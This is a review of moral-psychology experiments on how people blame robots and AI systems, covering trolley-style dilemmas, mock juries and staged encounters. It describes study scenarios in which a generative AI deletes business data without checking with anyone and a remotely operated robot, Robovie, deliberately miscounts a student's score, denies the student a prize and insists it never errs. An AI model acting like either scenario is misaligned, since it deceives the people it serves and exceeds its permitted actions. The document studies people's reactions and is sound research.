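# How people attribute blame and intent to robots and AI systems: the experimental evidence

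## What a blame experiment measures

Blame experiments belong to moral psychology, the study of how people make moral judgments. Researchers describe a harmful event to volunteers, say that a person, a robot or a computer program caused it, and ask how wrong the act was, whether the agent meant it and how much blame the agent deserves. Psychologists have run such studies with machines since the 1990s, and since 2015 they have often given volunteers the same story with a human as the agent for some and a robot for others. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2024) reviews the results and concludes that people react to a machine's errors with the same range of responses as to a person's, including anger and blame, although neither means anything to the machine. The review does not address whether a machine can really be guilty, which is a question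 for philosophers. The experiments measure people's judgments, which depend heavily on how the question is worded.

### Seven questions about one burn

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) used eight similar stories to find out what goes into a moral judgment. In one, Jenny is taking a sculpture class and welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. The heat travels down the metal and burns her partner's hand, which Jenny neither wanted nor foresaw.

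Jenny clearly caused the burn and clearly did not do so intentionally, but the moral questions are harder. Cushman wrote eight versions of each story, varying whether the agent wants the harm, whether the agent expects it, and whether it happens (in the harmless versions, Jenny's partner lets go in time). Volunteers on a website each read eight stories and rated them from 1 to 7, with 160 people answering each question. The table shows the share of the variation in average ratings that each factor explained. The rest comes from noise and interactions between the factors.

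| What people rated | Agent expects harm | Agent wants harm | Harm happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong the behavior was | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| How permissible or forbidden it was | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame the agent deserves | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment the agent deserves | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Judgments of wrongness and permissibility depend almost entirely on Jenny's mental state. Blame depends on it too, but the burn itself affects blame much more than it affects the other two judgments. So people see little wrong in what Jenny did by accident but still blame her slightly for the injury. The law often works the same way. Cushman opens with two men who drive home drunk in Massachusetts. One hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine, while the other hits a girl and faces at least two and a half years in prison.

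A further experiment used stories in which Jenny tries to burn her partner, the partner lets go, and the partner then picks up a different piece of hot metal and gets burned anyway. People blamed Jenny less in these stories than when nobody got hurt at all. Cushman explains this as a competition between two processes. In one, people start with a harm and look for whoever caused it, while in the other they start with an act and consider the mind behind it. On this account, when the harm has another cause, the first process doesn't lead people to blame Jenny.

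People can judge permissibility and wrongness differently, although the two look like one judgment in the table. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, describes an experiment with the trolley dilemma, in which someone can switch a runaway train onto a side track where it will kill one person instead of several. Of those asked whether switching was permissible, 65% said yes. In a second group, 49% called switching wrong, more than the roughly 35% expected if "wrong" simply meant "not permissible". Other researchers have found nearly identical ratings for wrong, forbidden and blameworthy. Malle suspects this result came from their method, since they asked about acts already performed and used rating scales for judgments people treat as yes-or-no. His explanation is plausible, but when he wrote, nobody had run the full comparison that would settle it.

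The word "responsibility" is ambiguous. Calling someone responsible for a burn can mean that they caused it, had a duty to take care, are a competent adult, or deserve blame. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) drops the word as "hopelessly equivocal". Other researchers keep the word but define it. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines responsibility as accountability for an event, given the agent's causal role and control, and treats blame as a judgment made only after considering excuses and justifications. Comparing two experiments on "responsibility" therefore requires checking what the participants read.

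Legal liability also differs from blame, and either can occur without the other. *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* (Alicke, 2000) describes a food plant manager who follows every safety precaution but still ships tainted meat, and who is liable under a strict liability statute despite having done nothing morally wrong. Conversely, people sometimes blame an AI system itself, but in American law it is not a legal person, so it cannot be a defendant or compensate anyone (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). In the European Union, strict liability covers AI products released from 9 December 2026, so a victim does not have to prove that a company was careless.

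### The Path Model of Blame

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe's theory describes the order in which people settle these questions. An observer first notices an event that violates a norm, then asks whether an agent caused it. If a storm caused it, the observer may be angry or sad but has nobody to blame. If an agent caused it, the observer judges whether the agent acted intentionally, and that judgment determines what the observer considers next.

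For an intentional act, people consider the agent's reasons, and a good reason can remove nearly all the blame. Malle's example is a father who hurts his daughter to pull sea urchin spines out of her foot. For an unintentional event, people consider whether the agent should have prevented it (obligation) and whether the agent could have (capacity). Capacity includes both foreseeing the harm and being physically able to stop it. People blame an agent for an accident only when they believe, or take for granted, that the agent had both the obligation and the capacity to prevent it.

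The fork depends heavily on intent, which in this theory has five components: desire, belief, intention, skill and awareness. People do not always judge intent by these components alone. They are more likely to call a foreseen side effect intentional when it is bad than when it is good, a pattern known as the side-effect effect.

In the model, Jenny caused the burn but did not intend it. Her obligation is clear enough, since anyone who welds owes some care to the person holding the metal. How much an observer blames her then depends on her capacity to prevent the burn. The observer will blame her a good deal if they think every adult knows that metal conducts heat, and less if they think a beginner could not have known. In the second case, they may go on to judge the teacher by the same steps.

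Nguyen and colleagues gave 199 Americans, acting as mock jurors, a set of cases, including one in which a generative AI system deletes important business data. The norm violation is obvious and the system did the deleting, but the question of cause is still difficult. Malle and colleagues count something as an agent open to blame only if the norm applies to it and it can understand norms, remember them and adjust its behavior to them. An observer who doubts that a computer program can do this may respond as people do when a dog bites a child in a park, and look for the owner.

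An observer who accepts the system as an agent next considers intent. If the loss was unintended, as Nguyen and colleagues meant it to be, the observer then asks whether the system should have checked with someone before deleting the data, and whether it could have. One of their jurors gave the system 65% of the fault because it had deleted the data without checking with anyone, and put no separate blame on the company behind it. Another gave the system 35%, reasoning that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed that. The AI system received at least some of the fault in 37% of the judgments of this case.

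Malle and colleagues report evidence that people follow this path. When participants could ask anything about a bad event, they asked mainly about cause, then about intent once they knew an agent was involved, then about reasons once they knew the act was intentional. The same order appeared when participants had only two seconds to accept or refuse a piece of information. In another test, people read, for example, that Eric broke Monica's arm, which most take to be an accident. Those who then learned Eric's reasons had to switch to treating the act as intentional, and they took longer to revise their blame than those who learned whether Eric could have prevented it.

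These tests came from the laboratory that proposed the theory. Nguyen and colleagues, who were outside it, tested the theory on AI cases. They asked jurors about the causal role, obligation and capacity of the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system, and used the answers to predict who should get more fault. The party ranked higher received at least as much fault as the other in 84% of pairs, compared with 58% when the shares were shuffled at random. The prediction that parties with identical answers would get similar shares held much less often, in 37% of pairs compared with 27% after shuffling. The model seems to predict fairly well who gets more blame, but not how much each party gets.

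### When the wish to blame comes first

Mark Alicke's culpable control model starts from much the same evidence. People consider whether the agent acted freely and on purpose (the link from mind to behavior), how much the act contributed to the harm (behavior to consequence), and whether the agent wanted and foresaw the result (mind to consequence). For Alicke, these three links together make up a person's control over what happened.

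This model differs in that observers also react immediately for or against the people involved, sometimes because of irrelevant traits such as looks or social group. A negative reaction leads to what Alicke calls blame validation, in which the observer exaggerates the agent's control, accepts weaker proof than usual, or looks for facts that support the blame. *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?* (Alicke, Rogers and Taylor, 2018) later went further, describing blame as automatic and arguing that people revise the criteria for blame to fit it.

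The best-known demonstration, *Culpable Causation* (Alicke, 1992), predates the model. In it, 174 students read about John, who drives about ten miles an hour over the limit and hits another car. The speed and the crash are the same in both versions, but in one John is hurrying home to hide an anniversary present from his parents, and in the other to hide a vial of cocaine. When asked for the primary cause of the accident, 43 of 87 students named John when he was hiding the present, and 69 of 87 did when he was hiding the cocaine.

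Malle and colleagues do not accept that this shows bias. A man rushing to hide cocaine may well drive faster and pay less attention than one rushing to hide a present, and Alicke did not measure whether the students assumed this. They also cite four studies in which participants lowered their blame about as readily as they raised it, whereas people who want to blame should raise it more readily. On the other side, Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, note that people can infer a bad mind from a bad outcome, and Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, argues that judgments of blame and cause may repeatedly influence each other. Malle concedes in a later review that most of the results fit several theories. To decide between them, researchers would have to measure the first reaction separately from blame and follow the sequence over time.

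In any study of machines that collects several ratings at once, a correlation between the ratings can fit both the Path Model and Alicke's model. For example, people who blame a chatbot more might also rate it as more in control. On the Path Model, the perceived control helps to produce the blame, whereas on Alicke's, a dislike of chatbots could produce both ratings.

### Two dimensions of perceived mind

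Both theories require the observer to see some kind of mind in the agent. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, studied what people perceive when they see a mind in something. In 2,399 online surveys, respondents compared 13 characters two at a time. The characters included a baby, a frog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey covered one mental capacity, such as feeling pain, or one personal judgment, such as which character the respondent liked more.

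The ratings of 18 capacities fell into two groups, perceived experience and perceived agency. Experience covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and seven other capacities. Agency covered self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. God scored high on agency and low on experience, a combination that could not be shown on a single scale from "no mind" to "full mind".

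The dimensions also correlated with different moral judgments. When respondents chose which of two characters would deserve more punishment for causing a death, their answers correlated strongly with agency (0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and weakly with experience (0.22). Reluctance to harm a character showed the reverse pattern, with correlations of 0.85 for experience and 0.26 for agency. This suggests that whether a robot seems able to plan matters more to blame than whether it seems able to suffer. But these are correlations across 13 very different characters. Only experiments that vary a machine's apparent mind while keeping the harm the same can test whether people blame a machine more because it seems to have more of a mind.

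### Reading the numbers

Nearly all the evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which people read a short story and rate the characters in it. Researchers randomly assign people to versions of the story that differ in one detail. The groups should otherwise be alike on average, so a reliable difference in their ratings can be attributed to that detail.

A blame experiment can show each person one version of a scenario (a between-subjects design) or several (a within-subjects design). Cushman combined the two by having everyone read all eight combinations of belief, desire and outcome, while nobody answered both the wrongness and the blame question. The choice of design can change the result. Malle and colleagues describe a study by Janice Nadler in which an agent's bad character raised blame when different people read about the good and the bad agent, but had no effect when the same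 people read about both. Nadler thinks people correct a bias once they notice it. Malle and colleagues think the comparison helps people see that character was not the cause. Either way, a study that shows each person both a human and a robot may get a different result from one that shows each person only one of them.

Researchers compare results on different scales using the effect size *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of ratings within a group (the standard deviation). Alicke's students also rated how much John caused the crash, from 0 to 10. In the version with oil on the road, the average was 7.65 for the cocaine story (standard deviation 1.56) and 6.54 for the present story (1.90). The difference is 1.11 and the pooled standard deviation is √((1.56² + 1.90²)/2) ≈ 1.74, so *d* ≈ 0.64. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a random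 reader of the cocaine story gives a higher rating than a random reader of the present story about two times in three.

That is a fair-sized effect, but it is the largest of three. The same calculation gives 0.29 when another driver runs a stop sign and 0.18 when a branch hides the sign. Each group had only about 29 students, so the true effect behind even the 0.64 could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.1 to 1.2. Among students who read about the present, replacing the oil with the careless other driver lowered John's rating by a *d* of about 1.4, more than twice the largest effect of motive.

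Shares of variation like those in Cushman's table describe ratings averaged over many readers, and averaging removes most of the disagreement between individuals. A meta-analysis that Malle and colleagues cite found a correlation of only 0.17 between the severity of an outcome and blame, or about 3% of the variation. That does not contradict Cushman's 22%, which came from averaged ratings and from comparing harm with no harm.

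Participants also infer motives that the story doesn't mention, and when a question doesn't fit the story, they answer a related one. For example, it is unclear what it means for an accident to be "forbidden", so participants asked to rate how forbidden an accident was may rate blame instead. Attention checks don't solve these problems because they only detect carelessness.

The gap between ratings and behavior is larger. Malle reports that about 40% of people say they intend to punish an unfair player in an economic game, but far fewer do so if they can avoid it. Fewer than 15% ask a stranger to pick up dropped litter. People who rate a fictional robot risk nothing and don't have to explain their ratings, whereas *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* stresses that in ordinary life communities expect people to back up their blame with evidence. A vignette can show that a detail changes people's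 judgments, and how strongly compared with other details, but not what an injured customer or a real jury would do. Still, there is no better source for some questions. Court records, for example, cannot show how much fault jurors would have assigned to AI systems, because these systems do not appear among the parties in real verdicts.

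## Interviews and laboratory encounters, 1995 to 2012

Friedman and Millett (1995), in *It's the Computer's Fault*, asked whether people who say this sincerely mean to blame the computer, since the remark isn't usually taken as a moral accusation. They interviewed 29 computer science undergraduates at a Californian research university for an hour and a half each. All 29 were men, because too few women were studying the subject there to make up half the sample. The students knew how programs work, so ignorance of the technology could hardly explain any blame they placed on a computer.

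### Two computer errors

The students judged two cases. In one, a computer system that administers radiation treatment makes an error and gives a cancer patient too much radiation. In the other, a system that evaluates job seekers makes an error and rejects a qualified worker. The interviewers also varied how much a human was involved. In the radiation case, for example, the system ran by itself, a hospital orderly operated it, or the attending physician oversaw it.

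On average, 21% of the 29 students (about six people) consistently blamed the computer itself. That share did not differ reliably between the two cases, or between a system running alone and one overseen by a physician. With so few students, the study could have missed a sizable effect of human oversight, and the true share among similar students could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 38%.

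Many more students saw some kind of agency in computers. Seventy-nine percent said that computers can make decisions, 45% said that computers have intentions, and 83% accepted at least one of these claims. Nearly all the students, whichever way they answered, pointed out that computers follow rules, but they disagreed about whether to call this deciding. One concluded that a computer makes "a decision but not an open-ended one", while another concluded that the programmer had already made the decision. Everyone who said that computers make decisions also said that computers do so differently from people. None of the students who thought computers have intentions could explain why, though the interviewers pressed them as hard as the others.

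The reasons for blame are more informative. Friedman and Millett compared what students said about the computer in the story with what they said about the system's designer, its operator and the organization's administrators. The percentages are shares of the reasons given, not of the students.

| | The computer | The people |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons to blame | It took part in the events that led to the harm (96%) | They fell short of a reasonable standard, for example through negligence (80%) |
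| Reasons not to blame | It lacks something that an agent needs to be open to blame (97%) | They did what one could expect (55%) or deferred to an authority (41%) |

In the Path Model of Blame, causing the harm is only the first step. The students also asked whether the people should and could have prevented it, but almost never asked this about the computer. Those who blamed the computer considered only its causal role, and those who didn't blame it thought it was the wrong kind of thing to blame. So the six or so students who blamed the computer may have meant little more than that it caused the harm. Or they may have reacted as Cushman thinks people do to accidents, by starting from the harm and looking for whatever produced it. The interviews don't show which explanation is right. The students' reasons were also coded less reliably than their verdicts, with a second coder agreeing with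 the first on 96% of the verdicts but only 74% of the reasons.

Friedman and Millett still found the result worrying, because even computer science students sometimes held a computer responsible. Some designers at the time wanted to build programs that engage their users socially. Friedman and Millett argued that designers should instead make clear to users which human is responsible.

### Computers as social actors

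The designers' enthusiasm came from a line of research that Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University called "computers are social actors". Its central claim is that people habitually apply social rules to computers, even though they know computers have no feelings or motives. Very small cues are enough to trigger this habit. *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993) reports an experiment in which people with computer experience evaluated computers' performance. They treated a computer's praise as more valid and friendlier when it praised another computer than when it praised itself, much as people discount boasting. They also responded to different voices as if each were a separate agent. In a later experiment, people did more work for a computer that had helped them earlier.

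Someone who blames a frozen computer may be following a social habit and would disown the accusation if asked about it. Friedman and Millett's long interviews gave students time to reflect, whereas the Stanford experiments tested how people respond without reflecting. The habit may also have faded. When researchers repeated early experiments about 30 years later, people no longer responded to desktop computers in the same social way, so the 1990s findings about blame may no longer hold either.

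When people work with a partner, they tend to take credit for success and blame the partner for failure, which psychologists call the self-serving bias. In *Are computers scapegoats?*, Moon and Nass (1998) tested whether people also do this to a computer they have worked with. People whose computer appeared to have a personality like their own blamed it less when the joint task failed, and gave it more credit when the task succeeded, than people whose computer seemed different from them.

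People do not automatically scapegoat more familiar software either. *Are interface agents scapegoats?* (2007) reports an experiment on how 202 Microsoft Office users reacted to the program's automated helpers. Users did not always take credit for successes and blame the software for failures. But the more autonomous the helper was, the more they blamed it for a failure.

The question of autonomy is more pressing for robots, because they move about and work alongside people. After watching a delivery robot at work in a hospital, Kim and Hinds ran an experiment, reported in *Who Should I Blame?* (2006), that varied how autonomous a robot was and whether it explained its behavior. When the robot was more autonomous, people gave it more of both the blame and the credit, and gave less to themselves and the other people involved. When the robot explained its behavior, people blamed each other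 less, but they did not blame the robot less.

In Friedman and Millett's interviews, by contrast, whether a computer ran alone or under human control made no detectable difference. The most likely explanation is the small sample, but the tasks also differed. The students reasoned about somebody else's accident, while Kim and Hinds's participants had just interacted with a robot and could also blame themselves.

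### Robovie's miscount

In the most elaborate of these studies, a robot wronged people in person. For *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) had 40 undergraduates each spend about 15 minutes with Robovie, a wheeled humanoid robot from the Japanese laboratory ATR. Robovie seemed to act on its own, but an operator controlled its speech and movement from another room. Robotics researchers call this the Wizard of Oz technique.

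*Coding Manual for the Study* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2013) contains the script. An experimenter introduces the student, and Robovie offers to shake hands. For about a third of the students, the arm failed to rise properly, and some took hold of the other arm instead. Robovie then shows the student a bonsai tree and talks about how it likes them. The experimenter contradicts Robovie about where the tree came from, Robovie insists, and the experimenter remembers that Robovie is right and apologizes. A little later, Robovie asks the student to move a ball out of its way. When the experimenter steps out to get some forgotten game materials, Robovie compliments the student's shoes and makes a small joke.

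The student then plays a scavenger hunt, with two minutes to spot as many of the 20 items listed on a card as possible and a $20 prize for finding seven. Robovie keeps count, and the experimenter leaves again. The researchers made the game easy enough for everyone to find at least seven items. Robovie then announces that the student found five and won't get the prize, regardless of the actual total.

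If the student objects, the operator chooses from a set of stubborn replies. Robovie says that it never makes such mistakes, suggests that the student seemed nervous, and adds, "I am responsible for making this judgment." A second experimenter interrupts when the dispute is settled or becomes repetitive, or when the student falls silent for ten seconds or raises their voice in anger. According to the University of Washington, most students argued with the robot, and some accused it of lying or cheating.

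The first experimenter then interviewed each student for 50 minutes. The experimenter asked whether Robovie was a living being or a technology, whether it could think, feel, be a friend or be forgiven, and whether it had free will. Students also rated from 1 to 7 how responsible and how accountable Robovie was for the lost prize. They used the same scales to rate two comparison cases, a human who causes the same harm and a vending machine that fails to return the right change. The experimenter revealed the hidden operator only near the end of the interview.

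Twenty-six of the 40 students (65%) held Robovie at least somewhat accountable. On average, they held it less accountable than the human and more accountable than the vending machine. Ackerman reports in *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots* that students split evenly between calling Robovie a technology and something between a technology and a living being. About three-quarters thought it could think and half thought it was conscious, but only around 30% thought it had emotions. This fits the split between perceived agency and perceived experience that Gray and colleagues found in 2007, although the Robovie study did not test whether either perception led to blame.

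The students quoted in the manual judged Robovie very differently. One rated it six or seven out of seven because it controlled whether the student got the $20. Another found it easy to forgive because it seemed childish, and a third hesitated because it was unclear what the robot had been programmed to do. The student most convinced of its free will cited the miscount, which a person in another room had in fact directed: "It wasn't like someone told him to do that. He did that himself."

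A later experiment by one of the team suggests that the students might have judged Robovie differently had they known a person was controlling it. Gary (2014), in *Adults’ Attributions of Psychological Agency, Credit, and Fairness*, showed 80 adults the same four-minute video of Robovie working with a person on a creative task. Half read that the robot was acting on its own, and half that somebody was controlling it remotely. Those who thought it was acting on its own attributed more agency to it and gave it more credit, and the difference in agency statistically accounted for the difference in credit. However, Gary measured credit for ideas, and people may not assign blame in the same way.

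The 65% is about three times Friedman and Millett's 21%, but too much else changed between the two studies to attribute the difference to the humanoid body. Kahn's team counted any degree of accountability, and their students had just lost real money, or thought they had, instead of hearing about a stranger's misfortune. The staging must also have raised the number. Robovie said it was responsible, denied that it could have malfunctioned, and had already won an argument with a human. The interviewer had just been chatting with it like a colleague, so a student who wanted to dismiss the incident as a malfunction had to contradict both of them.

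The wording may have added some noise to the ratings. The interviewers had an example to explain how "responsible" differs from "accountable", but the manual has separate codes for giving it at the start, at the end or not at all. Some students may therefore have rated the two words before anyone explained the difference.

### The missing human

The staged encounter made people really angry at a machine, which few vignette experiments can do, but it included no human scorekeeper for comparison. After fifteen minutes with the robot, students only imagined a person who miscounted the items, refused to check and withheld the $20. They then rated the person, the robot and the vending machine one after another in the same interview. Placing the robot between the other two is a natural answer when all three are rated together. Students who met only a human scorekeeper might have excused an honest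 mistake, or been angrier at being called nervous by someone who should know better. The vending machine is an even weaker comparison because it behaved differently, keeping some change without arguing.

The people Friedman and Millett asked about had different roles from the computer. Neither the designer who wrote faulty code nor the physician who failed to notice an overdose did what the computer did, so the blame they received is little evidence of how students would judge a technician who set the dose wrong by hand. Kim and Hinds compared more and less autonomous robots, and Moon and Nass compared computers that seemed similar to or different from their users. Those comparisons can show what raises or lowers blame for a machine, but not whether people judge the machine more harshly or more leniently than a person, or by different standards. Testing that requires changing the agent while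 keeping the act, the harm and the circumstances the same. Researchers first ran such a comparison on a moral dilemma in 2015.

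## The same dilemma with a human or a robot, from 2015

*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reported the first direct comparison of people's moral judgments of a human and a robot. Its two online experiments, with 316 people in all, used a trolley dilemma set in a coal mine. The main character was a repairman in some versions and "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" in others.

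The repairman or robot is checking the rail switches and sees four miners on a train that has lost its brakes and steering. The train is about to hit a wall, which would kill all four. Flipping a switch would send it onto a long side rail, where it would slow down and the four would live. But the train would kill a miner working on the side rail, who is wearing a headset against the noise of a power tool. The reader then learns whether the agent flipped the switch. Philosophers call the choice to save the greater number utilitarian, and the refusal to kill regardless of the numbers deontological.

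The mine setting makes it believable that a robot would be standing next to a switch, and researchers can swap the human and the robot by changing a few words. Chen and Xie were still using the story in 2026. Readers rated blame on a slider, and the table shows their average ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. Scheutz and Malle's *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* reports these averages for the 2015 study.

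| | Flips the switch | Does nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60 | 12 | 48 |
| Robot | 40 | 29 | 11 |

The human got an average of 36 points of blame across both decisions and the robot got 34.5, so an experiment that ignored the decision would have found almost no difference between them. But the human got 48 points more blame for flipping the switch than for doing nothing, while the robot got only 11 more. The asymmetry is the difference between those two gaps, 37 points, which statisticians call an interaction. People blamed the robot 20 points less than the human for killing one miner, and 17 points more for letting four die.

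Judgments of the human and the robot differed more on wrongness. Forty-nine percent of people said it was wrong for the human to flip the switch, and 15% said it was wrong for the human to do nothing. For the robot, the figures were 13% and 30%. Later papers by the same team sometimes say that people in the original study blamed the robot more for doing nothing than for acting. In 2015, more people did call it wrong for the robot to do nothing than to act, but they blamed the robot, like the human, more for acting.

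The claim in the paper's subtitle, that people apply different moral norms to humans and robots, has held up less well than the blame result. When the team later reanalyzed the 127 answers about whether flipping the switch was permissible, 73.5% permitted it for the robot and 65.4% for the human, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hristova and Grinberg's *Should Robots Kill?* also presented moral dilemmas involving artificial agents in these early years. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz later judged that several of the pair's findings were in the same direction as the mine train results, but the sample was small and the methods differed.

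### How the story is worded

In the 2015 story, the single miner's death is a side effect. The side rail is long enough to slow the train, so the four would survive even if nobody were working there. Scheutz and Malle rewrote the story so that hitting the miner is what slows the train, which makes his death the means of saving the others. Among 199 people who read this version, the human-robot asymmetry disappeared. They blamed the agent about twice as much for acting as for doing nothing (41.6 against 21.5), whether the agent was a human or a robot.

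Scheutz and Malle suggest that people hold humans and robots to the same standard when the killing is a means to an end. They also note that their version stressed that the four "can be saved". The new version also has the agent decide whether to "direct the train toward the single miner", and this change may matter more. A later experiment by the same team used that phrase in a story with the original side rail and found that the phrase alone removed the asymmetry. The new version may therefore have removed it by drawing attention to the victim.

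Scheutz and Malle also had everyone judge the other agent afterwards. When people judged the human first, 14% called the human's inaction wrong, but 35% did so after judging a robot that did nothing. Scheutz and Malle guess that doing nothing looks like machine behavior after a robot has just done it, and that people expect better of a human.

### What the robot looks like

Readers of the phrase "state-of-the-art repair robot" have to picture the robot themselves. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), Malle and Scheutz paired the text with a drawing of a repairman, a humanoid robot, a mechanical-looking robot or a stationary AI that watches the mine through cameras. The text was identical for the two robots.

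In the first experiment, with 633 people, participants blamed the mechanical robot more for doing nothing (31.4) than for acting (24.0), but blamed the human far more for acting (47.9) than for doing nothing (27.8). They also blamed the humanoid robot and the AI more for acting, by about 10 points in the humanoid robot's case. Malle and Scheutz suggest that a machine-like body makes people think of a rational agent untroubled by guilt, from which a calculated sacrifice seems more acceptable. A humanlike body could also suggest to people that the robot has a mind, a possibility that later experiments examined more directly.

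The evidence is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. The direct comparison between the two robots was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.11, meaning that chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in nine). A second experiment, with 941 people, found no reliable asymmetry even between the human and the mechanical robot, which Malle and Scheutz report as a failed replication. A third experiment changed the story so that the agent had to open a chute and drop a heavy cart onto the tracks, and the asymmetry for the mechanical robot reappeared, at *p* = 0.08. It also reappeared among people who saw only text, but the reported *p* of 0.031 is for a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test gives about 0.06.

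### A missile strike

Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz found a different pattern in *AI in the Sky* (2017), which used a dilemma based on the plot of the film *Eye in the Sky*. The military is about to fire a missile at terrorists who are preparing a suicide bombing when a child enters the blast zone. The commanders have approved the strike, and a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI must decide whether to launch the missile or cancel.

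Here people blamed the human more for holding back. In the first study, with 720 participants, the extra blame for canceling rather than launching was 14.4 points larger for the pilot than for the artificial agents. In a second study, which compared the pilot only with the AI, the difference was 19.2 points. The team published a longer account in 2019. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* summarizes that account as finding that people blamed the pilot far more for canceling than for launching, but blamed the artificial agents about the same for either.

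People may have blamed the agents differently because they thought a pilot had a stronger duty to launch. To check this, Malle and colleagues asked participants what the agent should do before telling them what it did. About 83% favored launching when the pilot was deciding, 83% when the AI was, and 80% when the drone was. These expectations were nearly the same for all three, so something else had to explain the difference in blame.

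The team proposed that people see a pilot as part of a chain of command, so orders excuse a pilot who launches and count against one who refuses, whereas a machine seems to stand outside the hierarchy. In a third study, the pilot checked in with the commanders and received full authority to decide. The extra blame for canceling fell from over 20 points to 8.5, although this change narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.07). The study also dropped the word "autonomous" from all but the first mention of the drone, and the asymmetry shrank until it was no longer detectable. Both results fit the proposal, but an asymmetry can be significant in one study and not in the next without having changed, and the third study didn't establish that the drone's new description made the difference.

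### Japan and the United States

If the asymmetry reflected American ideas about robots, it should differ in a country with other ideas. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, tested this in Japan, where Komatsu had earlier used a translated story and not found the American pattern. They first ran the switch story with 503 Japanese participants, then ran the chute story in both countries at the same time. The final analysis of the chute story included 712 Japanese students and 422 Americans.

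Japanese participants were less likely than Americans to say the robot couldn't be morally judged (19% against 25% in the chute study). They were also more willing to let a robot open the chute (51%) than a human (40%), while Americans made no such distinction (55% and 57%). Blame followed the same pattern in both countries. The human and the robot received similar blame for opening the chute (41.2 and 42.4 points), but the robot received more than the human for refraining (23.7 against 14.3).

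The next table compares the mine experiments. Each middle column shows how much more blame an agent got for acting than for doing nothing, and the last column is the human's figure minus the robot's. For experiments that used drawings, the robot's figure is for the mechanical robot.

| Experiment | Human | Robot | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and colleagues, 2015, switch | 48 | 11 | 37 |
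| Malle and Scheutz, first experiment, neutral wording | 20.1 | −7.4 | 27.5 |
| Malle and Scheutz, second experiment | 18.1 | 13.4 | 4.7 |
| Malle and Scheutz, chute, text only | 30.7 | 0 | 30.7 |
| Malle and Scheutz, chute, with drawing | 17.7 | −5.1 | 22.8 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, switch, Japan | 16.3 | 5.9 | 10.4 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, chute, both countries | 26.9 | 18.7 | 8.2 |

The effect goes in the same direction in every study, which is the best argument that it is real. Its size varies widely, and the two largest samples (the failed replication and the two-country study) gave the two smallest estimates. We would expect this if the first study was small and happened to overestimate a modest effect. Scheutz and Malle put the average across their American studies, which included more than 3,000 people, at *d* = 0.25, or a quarter of the typical spread between individuals. In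 the chute study it was 0.15, and the American half of that sample did not by itself show a significant difference in blame for doing nothing.

### Who counts as a judge of robots

In most of these studies, between a sixth and a third of the people who read about a robot rejected the premise that it could be blamed. They wrote that a machine has no moral compass, or that it only follows its program and the programmers are to blame. In the strike study, 29% said such things about the AI and 51% about the drone. The researchers usually exclude these people, since someone who thinks blaming a robot is meaningless cannot say how much blame it deserves.

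Excluding people who reject the idea of blaming a robot is reasonable, but it affects what the result means. The team's usual summary is that humans and robots get equal blame for acting, and that robots get more for doing nothing. In the chute study, the researchers excluded 151 of the 703 people who read about a robot. If all 151 had set the blame slider to zero, as such participants often do, and were spread evenly over the two decisions, including them would lower the robot's average blame from 23.7 to about 19 for doing nothing and from 42.4 to about 33 for opening the chute. The human's averages were 14.3 and 41.2. The difference between these two human-robot gaps would grow a little, to about 12 points, but most of it would now come from people blaming the robot *less* for acting. So the claim that people are harder on a robot that stands by describes those who accept that a robot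 can be blamed better than it describes the public as a whole.

### Why people excuse the human

In 2025, Malle et al. brought the series together in the journal *Cognition*. They concluded that, across the studies, people apply similar norms to humans and robots but mitigate their blame less for the robot. This reverses the emphasis of the 2015 paper, and the two-country data support the change. Only the Japanese participants had different norms for the two agents, but the asymmetry in blame appeared in both Japan and America, so different norms are unlikely to have caused it.

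In the Path Model of Blame, observers who decide that an agent acted on purpose go on to consider its reasons, and a good enough reason reduces blame. All the agents in these stories act on purpose, so the difference in blame could arise at this step. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people can easily simulate the repairman's decision. They can imagine having a hand on the switch, knowing that someone will die because of what they do, and being unable to go through with it. They excuse the repairman because they might have done the same. They find a robot's decision harder to simulate, so they don't excuse the robot in the same way.

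Some of the evidence fits this explanation well. If people excuse the human's reluctance, the asymmetry in blame should be strongest among those who think there is something to excuse. In the chute study, participants who had said that opening the chute was permissible, and then learned that the agent had not opened it, gave the robot almost 17 points more blame than the human (*d* = 0.53). The results were nearly identical in the two countries. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because more people in Japan said that opening the chute was permissible for the robot than for the human, and the two groups may have differed in other ways too.

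Other results don't fit the explanation well. A repairman who flips the switch faces the same conflict as one who doesn't, so he should get some sympathy too. Yet in 2021 people blamed a human who flipped the switch about as much as a robot that did, and in 2015 they blamed the human considerably more. Inner conflict may explain hesitation better than it explains a killing, but that claim needs its own evidence. A stationary AI should also be among the hardest things to put oneself in the place of, yet in 2016 people blamed it in the same pattern as the human. Malle and Scheutz suspect that readers had no picture of an "AI" and relied on a general sense of what is right.

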